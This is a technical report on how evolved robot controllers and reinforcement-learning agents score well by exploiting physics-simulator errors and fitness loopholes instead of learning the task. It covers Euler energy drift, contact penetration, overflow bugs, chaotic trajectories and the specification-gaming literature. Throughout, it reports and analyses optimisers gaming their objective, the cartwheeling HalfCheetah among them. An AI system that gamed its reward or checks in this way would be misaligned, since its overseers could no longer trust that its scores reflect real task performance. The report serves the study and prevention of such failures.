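# How evolved controllers exploit physics simulators instead of learning the task

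## Evolved controllers, simulators and specification gaming

Evolutionary robotics designs robots, or parts of them, with a search process modelled on natural selection. The part is usually the controller, the program or neural network that turns sensor readings, or simply the time, into motor commands. An evolutionary algorithm scores many candidate controllers, keeps the better ones and varies them to make the next generation. Early researchers often scored controllers on physical robots. Most now use a simulator, a program that computes how a body would move, because trials on hardware take time, wear the robot out and sometimes break it, as *Evolved embodied phase coordination enables robust quadruped robot locomotion* (2019) recounts.

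Simulators are approximate, and the algorithm selects only for the score. A controller may score well because of a numerical error, faulty contact physics or one lucky trajectory. Such a controller often fails on different terrain, in another simulator or on the real machine. Two nested loops help explain how this happens. The evolutionary loop runs over generations, and the simulator's loop runs many times a second within each trial.

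### One walker, many generations

*Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) describes a simple walking robot with four legs and eight motorised joints. Each motor swings back and forth along a sine wave. Two numbers between 0 and 1 set the shape of all the waves, so a candidate controller is just a pair such as (0.40, 0.70).

To score that pair, the computer puts the simulated robot at a starting point, runs the controller for a fixed time, perhaps ten seconds, and measures how far the body has travelled. One such trial is called a rollout, and the distance, say 620 millimetres, is the candidate's fitness. The computer then scores every other pair in the population the same way.

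The next steps are selection and variation. Taylor and Massey describe a typical procedure in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*. Around 2000, they rebuilt a well-known 1994 system by the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims on ordinary PCs. Their population held 300 candidates, and the best 60 went into the next generation unchanged. To fill the other 240 places, the program repeatedly drew two candidates and, nine times out of ten, made the fitter one a parent. It then copied that parent or combined it with a second one from the top fifth, and added a couple of random mutations. Their candidates encoded bodies as well as controllers, but the loop is the same for the two-number walker. A mutation might turn (0.40, 0.70) into (0.43, 0.70), and a combination might take the first number from one parent and the second from another. Taylor and Massey's runs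 of 50 to 100 generations, or up to 30,000 rollouts, took four to eight hours each.

Other evolutionary algorithms vary their candidates differently. CMA-ES, for instance, draws them from a bell-shaped distribution over the parameters. After each generation, it shifts and reshapes the distribution to favour the values that scored well.

In all of these schemes, the algorithm receives only one number from each rollout. Whether the legs swung in a recognisable gait or the body skidded along on its side affects selection only if the fitness formula measures it.

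### One update of the simulator

During a rollout, the simulator repeatedly advances the physics by a short interval called the time step. Each update starts from the current state, which is the position and velocity of every body part, and the controller receives the readings the robot's sensors would produce in that state. The controller returns motor commands, and the simulator computes the forces from those commands, gravity, drag and the limits of the joints.

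Next, the simulator checks the geometry for contacts. If a foot overlaps the ground, the simulator has to push it out. Some simulators do this with a stiff imaginary spring whose force grows with the depth of the overlap. Others, including the commercial engine that Taylor and Massey used, solve a set of equations for the forces that would keep the surfaces apart.

Last comes integration, which turns forces into motion. The simplest rule, Euler's method, holds velocity and acceleration constant over the time step *h*:

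*x*(*t* + *h*) = *x*(*t*) + *h* · *v*(*t*)

*v*(*t* + *h*) = *v*(*t*) + *h* · *a*(*t*)

Here *x* is position, *v* is velocity and *a* is acceleration (force divided by mass). The next update starts from the new position and velocity. With a step of 0.05 seconds, which Taylor and Massey usually used, a ten-second rollout takes 200 updates.

A simulator computes nothing between updates, which introduces errors. Under Euler's method with a step of 0.05 seconds, a ball dropped from rest falls 4.66 metres in the first second, while the true figure is 4.91. A foot moving at one metre per second travels five centimetres between contact checks. Halving the step halves both the ball's error and the distance the foot travels unchecked, but doubles the computation. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists this trade-off among the reasons simulation differs from reality.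 It also lists simplifications that reduce the computation needed for contact physics, such as treating a contact as a single point, and the modelling of links as perfectly rigid when real ones bend and vibrate.

### Scoring well without walking

Achieving high fitness without the intended skill is a form of specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In evolved controllers, this fitness can come from three quite different sources, so it is useful to identify which one is responsible.

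In the most famous example, the simulated physics was correct, but the scoring formula counted falling as locomotion. Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of creatures made of jointed blocks, and scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from the field, reports that this produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Some turned somersaults, which kept their speed up a little longer. A centre of mass that drops by one metre releases enough energy for a speed of about 4.4 metres per second, and a real tower would topple just as fast. Sims fixed the problem by adding a settling period before scoring, in which the simulator ran with the muscles switched off and no ground friction until the centre of mass stopped sinking, so that any tower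 had already collapsed when scoring began.

Taylor and Massey saw exploits similar to the falling towers. Some of their swimmers gave a single push and coasted to a halt. Other creatures started folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which shifted their centre of mass and earned them a distance score. Taylor and Massey tried scoring each creature by whichever body part had moved least, and found that even "move forwards" took considerable experimentation to express as a formula.

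In a simulator exploit, by contrast, the score depends on an error or artefact of the simulator. Krakovna and colleagues cite a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Sims reported other cases, including swimmers that twitched small body parts to gain thrust from integration errors. A real robot could not reproduce these behaviours.

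In the remaining case, the physics is correct and the fitness formula is reasonable, but the controller succeeds only from one starting state or on one terrain. A walker that lifts its feet two millimetres, for example, would walk efficiently on a perfectly flat floor but trip on the edge of a carpet. Where the motion is chaotic, tiny differences grow exponentially until the outcomes are unrelated, so a slightly different starting posture may be enough to make the controller fail. The purest example involves no simulator. Lehman and colleagues describe how Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit directly on a physical chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations it did so perfectly, but only at the temperature of the laboratory and with the help of manufacturing quirks of that particular chip.

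Two changes usually distinguish these cases. With a more accurate simulator, the sliding walker loses its score but the toppling tower keeps it. With the same simulator but different ground or a different starting posture, the two-millimetre walker fails. The categories can overlap, since a controller may need both a contact error and the one exact posture that triggers it. From here on, this report covers simulator exploits and controllers fitted to a single start or terrain, and mentions loopholes in the fitness formula only for contrast.

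### Is a simulator bug a misspecified task?

Researchers disagree on how to classify the sliding walker. Krakovna and colleagues count it as specification gaming, because they use "task specification" broadly to include the training environment as well as the reward. They trace the underlying problem to the designer's false assumption that simulated ground behaves like real ground, rather than to the bug itself. Because of that assumption, the task in the code differed from the one the designer intended. They call this a "failure of abstraction" and argue that it can also occur without a simulator. For example, someone who sets up a system to optimise real traffic may implicitly assume that the routing software has no security holes.

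The other reading puts the trouble in the step from training conditions to new ones, and calls it overfitting or distribution shift. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, give it a mathematical form. (Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial, error and reward, and meets the same difficulty.) Suppose the simulator's masses, friction coefficients and delays are uncertain, and training uses *n* sampled settings of them. Let *J*(*θ*) be the expected score of controller *θ* over all possible settings, and *Ĵₙ*(*θ*) its average over the *n* samples. Their "simulation optimization bias" is

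*b* = E[max *Ĵₙ*(*θ*)] − max *J*(*θ*) ≥ 0

where each maximum runs over all controllers. In words: the winner's score on the sampled settings exceeds, on average, the best that any controller could really achieve across the whole range. They describe this excess as over-fitting to the settings met in training.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) draws a formal distinction that tends to support the same view. It compares the reward function used in training with a hidden performance function that expresses what the designer wants. A problem is one of specification if the two functions differ, and one of robustness if they are identical but the system still does badly. Read strictly, this puts the sliding walker under robustness, because distance covered is both what the fitness function measures and what the designer wants. The error is in the physics, which the formalism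 keeps separate from the reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) likewise lists reward hacking and distributional shift as separate problems, and Lehman and colleagues classify Sims's toppling towers under misspecified fitness functions but his twitching swimmers under "unintended debugging". These are not rival schools, however, since the 2017 and 2020 works share four authors, including Krakovna and Leike.

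The broad reading fits simulator exploits better. More data from the same source cures ordinary overfitting, but ten thousand more rollouts in a simulator with a contact bug only give the controller more chances to exploit the bug. Muratore and colleagues' bias also misses the bug if every sampled setting shares it, because the faulty collision code inflates both terms of the subtraction. The difference can then be small even when the controller is worthless on hardware. Someone has to correct the assumption about the physics, as the word "misspecified" suggests.

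When the simulator's physics is accurate, overfitting explains the failure better than a misspecified task does. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show that a system can pursue the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. In a small grid world, they rewarded agents for collecting apples and penalised them for colliding with monsters. Shields gave protection but earned no reward. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters, and they switched to collecting apples. Both groups had the same reward, so the difference came from the wider range of situations in the longer episodes. Shah and colleagues reserve the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases like this, in which a system competently pursues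 the wrong goal. An evolved walker that trips on its first slope has a simpler problem, because its ability to walk does not generalise to the new terrain.

### The reality gap

Roboticists have their own term for the most expensive version of the problem. The reality gap, in the sense usual in evolutionary robotics, is the difference between a controller's performance in simulation and its performance on the physical robot. Aljalbout and colleagues split the idea in two. They keep "reality gap" for the mismatch between the simulated and the real environment, and call the difference in scores the "performance gap":

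*G* = |*J*_sim(*π*) − *J*_real(*π*)|

where *π* is the controller and *J* its expected score in each environment. The older usage, in which "reality gap" means the difference in performance, is the one that applies below, but their distinction brings out that *G* belongs to a controller and a simulator together. *Crossing the Reality Gap* mapped the fitness of its two-number walkers both in simulation and on the robot, and found many pairs that walked well in both alongside others that did so only in simulation. A simulator can therefore be wrong in places and still yield a controller that works, provided the controller does not depend on those places. Evolution offers no such assurance: *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (2015) observes that it tends to exploit simulation-specific features that the real world lacks.

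Moving a controller to new terrain and moving it to a real robot both change the conditions under which it is tested. Write the fitness as *f*(*θ*, *c*), where *θ* is the controller and *c* is everything else about the trial, including the starting state, the ground, and the physics, simulated or real. Selection raises *f* at the values of *c* used in training, and in both cases the engineer wants to know whether *f* stays high at another value. The question still arises when controllers evolve on hardware. *Real World Morphological Evolution is Feasible* (2020), which relied purely on experiments with a physical robot, points out that a discrepancy remains unless the robot evolves in the environment where it will later work.

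*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, divides the reality gap into errors in the dynamics, errors in sensor readings, training that does not cover the situations the robot will meet, and a success criterion that accepts behavior that would not count as success in reality. The last is the fitness loophole discussed earlier. Each problem needs a different remedy, so an engineer has to identify which one is present before changing anything.

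Testing a controller on held-out terrain, which never contributed to fitness, takes one more rollout and changes one thing at a time, while testing it on the robot takes far more effort and changes the motors, the sensors and the floor all at once. But the terrain test leaves the simulator's errors in place. A walker that slides along because of a contact bug may slide just as well over new simulated hills, and its score on them would look like evidence of a robust gait.

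## Free energy from numerical and contact errors

A simulated robot can get part of the energy it uses to slide along the floor from errors in the simulator, whereas a real robot has to get it from its battery. These errors occur when an update leaves a body with more energy than the motors and gravity have given it. The surplus is usually tiny, but a ten-second rollout with a time step of 0.01 seconds contains a thousand updates, and a controller that triggers the same error in most of them can travel a long way.

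### Energy from integration

Sims's twitching swimmers gained energy from errors in numerical integration. Lehman and colleagues report that his simulator initially used Euler's method, which worked well for typical movements but accumulated errors in fast ones, and that twitching drove the creatures through the water at unrealistic speeds.

A mass on a spring shows how Euler's method adds energy. The spring gives the mass an acceleration of −*ω*²*x*, where *x* is the displacement and *ω*, the angular frequency, is 2π times the number of oscillations per second. If the mass is *m* and its velocity *v*, the total energy is

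*E* = ½*m*(*v*² + *ω*²*x*²)

An ideal spring keeps *E* constant for ever. With a prime marking each new value, Euler's two update rules become, for this mass:

*x*′ = *x* + *hv*

*v*′ = *v* − *hω*²*x*

Putting these into the energy formula gives

*E*′ = ½*m*[(*v* − *hω*²*x*)² + *ω*²(*x* + *hv*)²] = [1 + (*hω*)²] *E*

because the cross terms, −2*hω*²*xv* and +2*hω*²*xv*, cancel. Every update multiplies the energy by 1 + (*hω*)², wherever the mass happens to be in its swing. The factor is always greater than one, so the errors never average out.

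With a time step of 0.01 seconds, a mass that swings once a second gains about 0.4% more energy per update, and after one second, or 100 updates, it has 1.5 times its original energy. A mass that swings five times a second gains nearly 10% per update and has about 12,000 times its original energy after one second. Cutting the time step to 0.001 seconds reduces that factor to 2.7 but requires ten times as many updates. For a time step *h* and angular frequency *ω*, the energy grows roughly as exp(*hω*²*t*) over *t* seconds as long as *hω* is small, so doubling the frequency quadruples the exponent, while halving the time step halves it.

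Sims's creatures were jointed blocks, but a joint limit that pushes a limb back towards the middle of its range acts much like a spring. The formula may also explain why the creatures twitched *small* parts. On a spring of stiffness *k*, *ω*² equals *k*/*m*, so halving a part's mass doubles the exponent. In the time a heavy part takes to multiply its energy by ten, a part with half the mass multiplies its energy by about a hundred.

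Water resistance drains this energy away only when movements are slow. If drag slows the part at a rate *cv*, the average factor per update becomes 1 − *hc* + (*hω*)², and the energy grows only when *hω*² exceeds *c*. With *h* = 0.01 seconds and *c* = 2 per second, which is enough drag to remove 86% of a coasting part's speed in one second, the break-even point is about 2.3 swings per second. A creature that paddles more slowly than this loses energy to the water, much as a real one would, so watching only slow creatures would not reveal the error. A creature that paddles faster gains energy from the numerical error and can use it to push against the water.

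By the time Sims published his system, it used a more accurate integration method that estimated its own error and adjusted the time step. A much simpler change also stops the runaway growth. Semi-implicit Euler, also known as symplectic Euler, updates the velocity first and then uses the *new* velocity to update the position:

*v*′ = *v* − *hω*²*x*

*x*′ = *x* + *hv*′

Most simulation frameworks work this way today, according to *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026). For the mass on a spring, this rule keeps *v*² + *ω*²*x*² − *hω*²*xv* exactly constant. The true energy differs slightly from that quantity, so it rises and falls during each swing but does not drift. In the example with five swings a second, the highest energy is never more than about 1.4 times the lowest, however long the rollout lasts.

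This holds only while *hω* is less than 2. With a time step of 0.01 seconds, the limit is about 32 swings per second, and above it the motion grows without bound. Legs rarely swing that fast, but a stiff spring between a foot and the ground easily exceeds the limit.

Higher-order methods reduce the error by evaluating the forces several times within each update. The classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta method evaluates them four times, and in the same example it *loses* about 0.13% of the energy in one second, but it is this accurate only where the forces change smoothly. A walker makes and breaks contact at every stride. Beker and colleagues warn that if a contact begins or ends partway through an update and the method does not locate that moment, the accuracy can fall to first order, which is no better than Euler's method.

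### Energy from contact

In a penalty method, the simulator pushes overlapping bodies apart with an imaginary spring. A spring of stiffness *k* pushes with a force *kδ* when the overlap has depth *δ*, and simulators usually add some damping. In the version of the robotics simulator Drake that *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) tested, *kδ* is multiplied by a factor that depends on the body's velocity. This makes the push stronger while the body is sinking in than while it is leaving, so the body bounces away with less energy than it had before the impact.

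Now let a body of mass *m* approach the ground at speed *v*. The simulator looks for contact once per update, so the body may be just above the surface at one check and as much as *vh* below it at the next. During that movement no spring slowed it down. When the spring appears, it is already compressed by up to *vh* and holds an energy of up to

½*k*(*vh*)²

while the body still has all of its kinetic energy, ½*mv*². Dividing the first by the second gives *kh*²/*m*. This is the factor (*hω*)² from the previous derivation in another form, because *ω*² = *k*/*m*.

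For a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, a mass of one kilogram and a time step of 0.01 seconds, the ratio is 10, so the spring can add ten times as much energy as the body had before the collision. Reducing the time step to 0.001 seconds lowers the ratio to 0.1.

A body that arrives at one metre per second would sink about three millimetres into a real surface of this stiffness before stopping. In the simulator with the coarse step, it can sink a centimetre, where the spring pushes with 1,000 newtons. The simulator applies this force for the whole of the next hundredth of a second, long after the body should have left the ground. Under semi-implicit Euler and without damping, the body leaves at nine metres per second, with 81 times its original energy. With the finer step, it leaves within 1% of its arrival speed.

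Softening the spring also helps. A stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre lowers the ratio to 0.1 even at the coarse time step, but it lets a one-kilogram body at rest sink a centimetre into the floor.

Constraint methods replace the spring with a set of conditions. For each possible contact, the simulator looks for a force *f* and a gap *d* between the bodies such that

*d* ≥ 0,  *f* ≥ 0,  *d* · *f* = 0

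Bodies must not overlap, and the ground can push but not pull, and only where it touches a body. The force on one foot changes the forces on the others, so the simulator has to solve for them all together, usually by repeated approximation.

These methods can still let bodies overlap. Abuelsamen (2026) notes in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of robot hands and the simulators used to train them, that some engines apply the no-overlap condition to velocities rather than positions. In those engines, any approach speed that remains after the solve produces an overlap of order *vh*. Some engines then push the bodies apart with a correction called Baumgarte stabilisation, which can work like a damped spring. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* reports that Bullet, an engine first written for computer graphics, relies on this correction when its solver stops early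 at its iteration limit.

Taylor and Massey, whose engine combined a constraint solver with this kind of correction, saw a more violent failure. Some of their creatures evolved movements with forces and speeds too great for a time step of 0.05 seconds. The solver failed to converge, the integrator produced wrong velocities, and the body parts flew off in random directions. The engine issued warnings when this was about to happen, so Taylor and Massey ended any rollout with too many warnings, and they also checked for implausibly high speeds. These checks catch explosions but would miss a creature that gains a little speed from a smaller error.

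### Soft robots, colliding corners and wall climbers

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved the bodies of soft robots made of cells. To save computation, their simulator set the time step for each robot based on its number of cells. It treated robots with fewer cells as more stable and gave them larger time steps.

This let evolution change the time step *h*. Lehman and colleagues describe how the robots shrank over the generations to only a few cells, so the simulator advanced them in large steps. Their lowest cells then moved into the ground between contact checks. The simulator corrected the overlap with an upward force that threw the robot up again, and the cycle repeated. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground. Since the ratio *kh*²/*m* grows with the square of the time step, doubling the step could quadruple the energy a robot gained from each contact.

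Cheney's team increased the damping at ground contacts, raised the minimum body size and changed how the time step was calculated so that cells penetrated the ground less. The damping removes some of the energy after the error occurs, while the other two changes make the error smaller. But extra damping also takes energy from robots that hop legitimately, a higher minimum size rules out small robots that might have moved well, and a smaller time step makes each rollout slower.

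Contact errors can also occur between parts of the same body. When Sims selected creatures for jumping, some knocked the corners of two of their body parts together. If the corners met in a particular way, an error in the collision code threw the whole creature into the air. In reality, clapping two limbs together in mid-air cannot raise a creature's centre of mass, because the limbs push on each other with equal and opposite forces. Sims corrected the code, and later runs produced creatures that moved without such tricks. His web page, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, includes a video of outtakes from the project.

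Corners remain difficult to simulate. To push two boxes apart, a simulator has to calculate where they touch and in which direction to push, and near a corner a small change in position can change that direction abruptly. Beker and colleagues cite Kenny Erleben's comparison of eight methods for generating contact points, none of which gave correct results in every test. They add that a better contact solver cannot compensate for wrong contact points. Taylor and Massey had built their creatures from cylinders with rounded ends instead of boxes to speed up collision detection, which also meant the creatures had no corners that could collide.

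A similar contact error occurred in NERO, a 2005 video game in which robot soldiers evolved while people played. Players could put up walls to teach the robots to go around obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that carried them up and over the vertical walls. Lehman and colleagues trace this to a little-known bug in the Torque game engine. After the developers fixed it, the robots evolved to walk around the walls.

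The players' lesson had no effect while the bug remained, because a robot that can climb any wall gains nothing from learning to steer. Game engines are especially likely to contain such errors. *ComFree-Sim* (2026) notes that early physics engines such as ODE, Bullet and PhysX were made mainly for animation and games, where plausible motion mattered more than accurate contact.

### The aircraft brake and the cartwheeling cheetah

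In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved control software for a system that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the braking pressure on the drums. Good software would stop the aircraft quickly without overstressing the aircraft, hook, cable or pilot. Feldt expected good solutions to take many generations to evolve, but nearly perfect ones appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

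He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he turned to the physics simulator. The evolved software was braking so hard that the calculated force became too large for the computer to store. The stored value rolled over to zero, as a mechanical odometer does after its highest reading. The simulator therefore recorded no force on the aircraft or the pilot, and the software received a perfect score for a landing that would have torn the aircraft apart.

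A finer simulation would not necessarily remove this error, because it involves neither the time step nor the contact rule. The usual protection is to check the range of each result and give the worst possible score to any rollout in which a number overflows. Feldt later used evolution deliberately to find faults in software, and Lehman and colleagues count that work among the foundations of search-based software engineering.

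A well-known case from reinforcement learning also involves an overflow. HalfCheetah is a standard test in the MuJoCo simulator. A two-dimensional animal with six motorised joints has to run to the right as fast as possible. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Rajan and colleagues, 2021), some of the trained cheetahs cartwheeled instead, and a few went so fast that the simulator stopped with an overflow error.

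Each cheetah learned a model of its own movement from recorded rollouts and used the model to plan its actions, but its score came from MuJoCo. The researchers searched for the best settings for this learning process, such as the learning rate. One of their methods, population-based training, was an evolutionary search that trained a group of cheetahs side by side. At intervals, the program replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly raised or lowered the copied settings by 20%.

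Zhang and colleagues inferred that the cartwheel developed from falling over, based on a variant of the search that returned a cheetah to an earlier saved version whenever its score dropped sharply. Stumbling cheetahs score badly, so this variant quickly removed them, and the whole population learned a fast run instead. Most of these runners scored around 10,000 in the experiments that tuned the planner. Without the rollback, some of the cheetahs that fell went on to turn the fall into a roll and one roll into the next. The best five averaged about 50,000 in the experiments that tuned model learning. The reward at each of the 1,000 steps is roughly the forward speed, so these scores correspond to average speeds of about 10 and 50 metres per second.

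The cartwheel might have been listed under misspecified fitness functions in Lehman's collection, since the reward depended on speed and ignored posture. Unlike the overflow in Feldt's brake, the cheetah's overflow did not increase its reward. Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, explain that the cheetah gained so much speed from consecutive cartwheels that the simulator could not keep up. They reproduce a warning of an invalid or huge acceleration about 40 seconds into a rollout, when the cheetah was already cartwheeling.

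It is less clear how much of the speed came from bad physics. The 2021 paper describes the result as a bug in HalfCheetah that lets the forward speed grow to infinity, which suggests that the simulator was adding energy well before it failed. But a simulated motor that delivers the same torque at any speed can keep accelerating a wheel-like body without any numerical error, whereas a real motor weakens as it spins faster. Zhang and colleagues did not separate the two explanations. Replaying the same cartwheel with half the time step could help separate them. Their co-author Nathan Lambert treats the case as an example of simulator exploitation in his Interconnects essay *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, but the published evidence establishes only a loophole in the reward followed by a numerical breakdown.

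### What current simulators still approximate

Programmers can correct a faulty corner collision once they know about it. Other contact errors are deliberate, because an exact calculation would be too slow or unreliable. *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023), by Quentin Le Lidec and colleagues, compares simulators against three physical rules. Bodies must not overlap and may push on each other only where they touch. Friction cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the force pressing the surfaces together, a limit known as Coulomb's law. Within that limit, friction must remove as much energy as possible, so it acts directly against the sliding.

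Satisfying all of these rules leads to a problem that is hard to solve reliably, so most simulators relax at least one of them. Abuelsamen uses the 2023 comparison to sort the engines that roboticists use in 2026:

| Contact model | Examples | Simplification | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear complementarity | Bullet, ODE, PhysX, DART | Replaces the round limit on friction with a pyramid | Friction leans towards the pyramid's corners and may not directly oppose the sliding |
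| Convex cone complementarity | MuJoCo, Drake | Relaxes the rule that bodies push only where they touch | Sliding bodies float slightly above the surface, and loaded ones sink into it |
| Full nonlinear problem | Dojo | None of the three rules | The problem is non-convex, so solving it is slower and less reliable |

In the convex models, a sliding body floats above the surface by roughly the time step times the friction coefficient times the sliding speed. With a time step of 0.01 seconds and a friction coefficient of 0.8, a foot sliding at one metre per second floats eight millimetres above the floor while the floor still supports it. Beker and colleagues list this lift-off among the artefacts to expect, along with a slow creep that lets objects slip out of a grasp. In return, simulator designers get a problem that always has a single solution, which standard methods can find. *CLASH* (2026)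 also describes the simplifications as trading accuracy for speed, and adds that softening a contact inevitably lets bodies penetrate each other.

In simulators with soft contacts, the depth to which a loaded foot or finger sinks depends on the chosen stiffness. Published depths are hard to compare, because they come from tests as different as a falling humanoid and a point mass at rest. Abuelsamen found no paper that reported the depth for a fingertip under the load of a grasp, although most work with robot hands depends on this contact.

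How much these errors matter depends on the task. Le Lidec and colleagues found that the choice of contact model hardly affected how well a simulated four-legged robot kept to its intended speed on flat ground, but it made a difference on rough, slippery terrain. Grasping is far more sensitive, because a hand holds a light object through many simultaneous contacts that are close to slipping. Abuelsamen describes an older test in which a simulated hand held a capsule in four physics engines. The largest time step at which the capsule stayed in the hand varied by a factor of 500 between engines. MuJoCo tolerated the largest step, but the researchers who ran the test had also written MuJoCo, and they cautioned that the other engines might do better with tuning.

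The result for the four-legged robot is encouraging, but it applies to a controller that was meant to hold a given speed. Evolution may favour controllers that slide, vibrate or stumble in ways an engineer would never choose. The contact models could therefore give similar results for ordinary walking but different results for the gait that evolution selects.

Knowing which simulator a team used is also no longer enough to predict its errors. The framework Isaac Lab can run on PhysX or on a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors, and the two have different contact errors. The newer engine Newton offers several contact solvers, so Abuelsamen recommends that papers report the solver and engine as well as the framework. Reproducing a suspicious gait also requires the time step and contact stiffness, because changing either can make the gait fail.

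### Why patching is not enough

Researchers made most of the repairs described here after noticing an odd movement or a suspiciously good score and tracing it to a particular error. This works well when the effect is obvious, such as a robot climbing a wall. An error that adds 10% to the speed of an otherwise normal walk is much easier to miss. Fitting the simulator to measurements from the real robot can reduce errors that nobody has noticed, but only for the kinds of movement in the measurements.

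The largest error can also hide smaller ones. When one exploit scores far higher than anything else, controllers that use it take over the population, and those that rely on a lesser flaw die out. Once the winning exploit is removed, controllers that use the lesser flaw can succeed. After patching a simulator, researchers therefore need to run evolution again from the start and check the winners as carefully as before. Taylor and Massey later tried a newer version of their engine and a competing product. The newer version was much more stable, but they concluded that every engine they had used became unstable in some situations.

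This problem also occurs outside robotics. Lehman and colleagues describe how William Punch worked with physicists to search for a stable, hollow carbon molecule similar to the buckyball, a cage of 60 carbon atoms. Stable molecules have low energy, so the fitness function was the physicists' own well-tested model of the energy between carbon atoms. The algorithm soon found arrangements with extremely low energy, in which all the atoms sat at the same point in space.

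Physicists working with Punch's team asked why its genetic algorithm had violated the laws of physics. The team asked in return why the physicists' model had allowed it. The physicists changed the model so that atoms could no longer overlap, and the team ran the search again. The team again found arrangements with excellent scores, but these broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

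## Chaotic dynamics and trajectories that cannot be repeated

A simulator without bugs can still give a high score to a run that will never happen again. This can happen when the motion is chaotic, because a single rounding error can change the rest of the run within seconds.

### How small differences grow

Suppose the same controller runs twice, from starting states that differ by a small distance δ₀. In chaotic motion, the difference after *t* seconds is roughly

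δ(*t*) ≈ δ₀ e^(λ*t*)

where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. If λ is positive, neighbouring trajectories separate. If it is negative, they converge.

Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so a position of around one metre carries a rounding error of about 10⁻⁷ metres. This error has to grow by a factor of a million to reach 0.1 metres, which takes ln(10⁶)/5, or about 2.8 seconds, if λ = 5 per second. The last seven seconds of a ten-second rollout therefore depend on rounding error. Double precision reduces the initial error to about 10⁻¹⁶ metres, but it still grows to 0.1 metres within 6.9 seconds, because each extra digit adds less than half a second.

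The gap stops growing once the two robots are doing unrelated things, since neither can move infinitely far. Chaos needs both the separation and this limit on distance. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) points out that an unstable balance point can produce a positive exponent without chaos. A pencil balanced on its tip, for example, has a positive exponent but only falls over.

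To estimate λ, *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) follows two nearby trajectories, records how fast they separate, and regularly shrinks the gap to keep it small. The result depends on the controller and damping as well as the body, so the same robot can be chaotic under one controller and stable under another.

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured such exponents for simulated robots with controllers trained by three reinforcement learning algorithms. The exponent was zero when the controllers did nothing, but a two-legged walker and a running cheetah both moved chaotically when their controllers acted. For a walker trained with Dreamer V3, one of the three algorithms, the exponent was 0.16 per control step, so a small difference doubled about every four steps. At 40 control steps a second, the exponent would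 be about 6 per second, close to the value in the example above. In another test, they tilted a walker's torso by at most 0.0005 degrees at the start. The runs had clearly separated after about 50 steps, and their total rewards varied widely.

### Impacts and changing contacts

Legged robots are prone to chaos because they keep hitting things. Suppose a small ball drops straight onto the top of a rounded stone of radius *r*, and in a second run it lands a distance δ to one side. The surface there slopes by an angle of about δ/*r*, which turns the rebound by 2δ/*r*. After the ball has travelled a distance *L*, the two runs are

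δ(1 + 2*L*/*r*)

apart. For a stone with a radius of one centimetre and a flight of ten centimetres, each bounce multiplies the difference by 21. Four such bounces turn 10⁻⁷ metres into about two centimetres, by which time the ball may hit the next stone in one run and miss it in the other.

Contacts still switch on and off on a flat floor, even though the floor itself does not spread trajectories in this way. If a robot lands on two feet almost at once, the body pivots around whichever foot touches first, and a difference of a thousandth of a millimetre can decide which foot that is. Small differences can also decide whether a foot near its friction limit sticks or slides, or whether a toe clears an edge or catches it. Soft bodies have many more places where this can happen because each cell on the underside can gain or lose contact separately. The elastic material then passes the disturbance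 to neighbouring cells.

Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, give rigid-body simulation with contacts as an example of a chaotic system. They add that keeping the simulated bodies out of contact can restore stability. This is of little use for walking robots, which have to touch the ground.

Shu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Physics, Different Gradients*, simulated a soft body made of a chain of masses and springs. They launched it many times at speeds that differed by about one part in a million, and calculated how sensitive each run was to its launch speed. When the chain bounced once off a single wall, the spread of these sensitivities stayed roughly constant. When it bounced back and forth between two walls, the spread grew about seventyfold over some 1,260 time steps. They did not measure a Lyapunov exponent, and they warn that the result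 does not establish chaos.

They also ran a falling chain in single and double precision. The relative difference between the two trajectories grew from 10⁻⁷ after the first step to 10⁻⁴ after 80 steps, but the score changed by at most about 0.02%. A trajectory can therefore drift considerably before the score changes noticeably.

### Numerical error or real chaos

A positive exponent can itself be a simulation error. In the earlier example of a spring that swings five times a second, Euler's method with a time step of 0.01 seconds also makes two runs move apart exponentially, with an exponent of about 4.7 per second, whereas a real spring has an exponent of zero. The false exponent approaches zero as the time step gets smaller.

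In a truly chaotic system, the Lyapunov exponent converges to a positive value as the time step shrinks. Trajectories computed with different time steps still diverge, however small the steps are, so an engineer can distinguish true chaos from an artifact of the time step by comparing exponents rather than trajectories.

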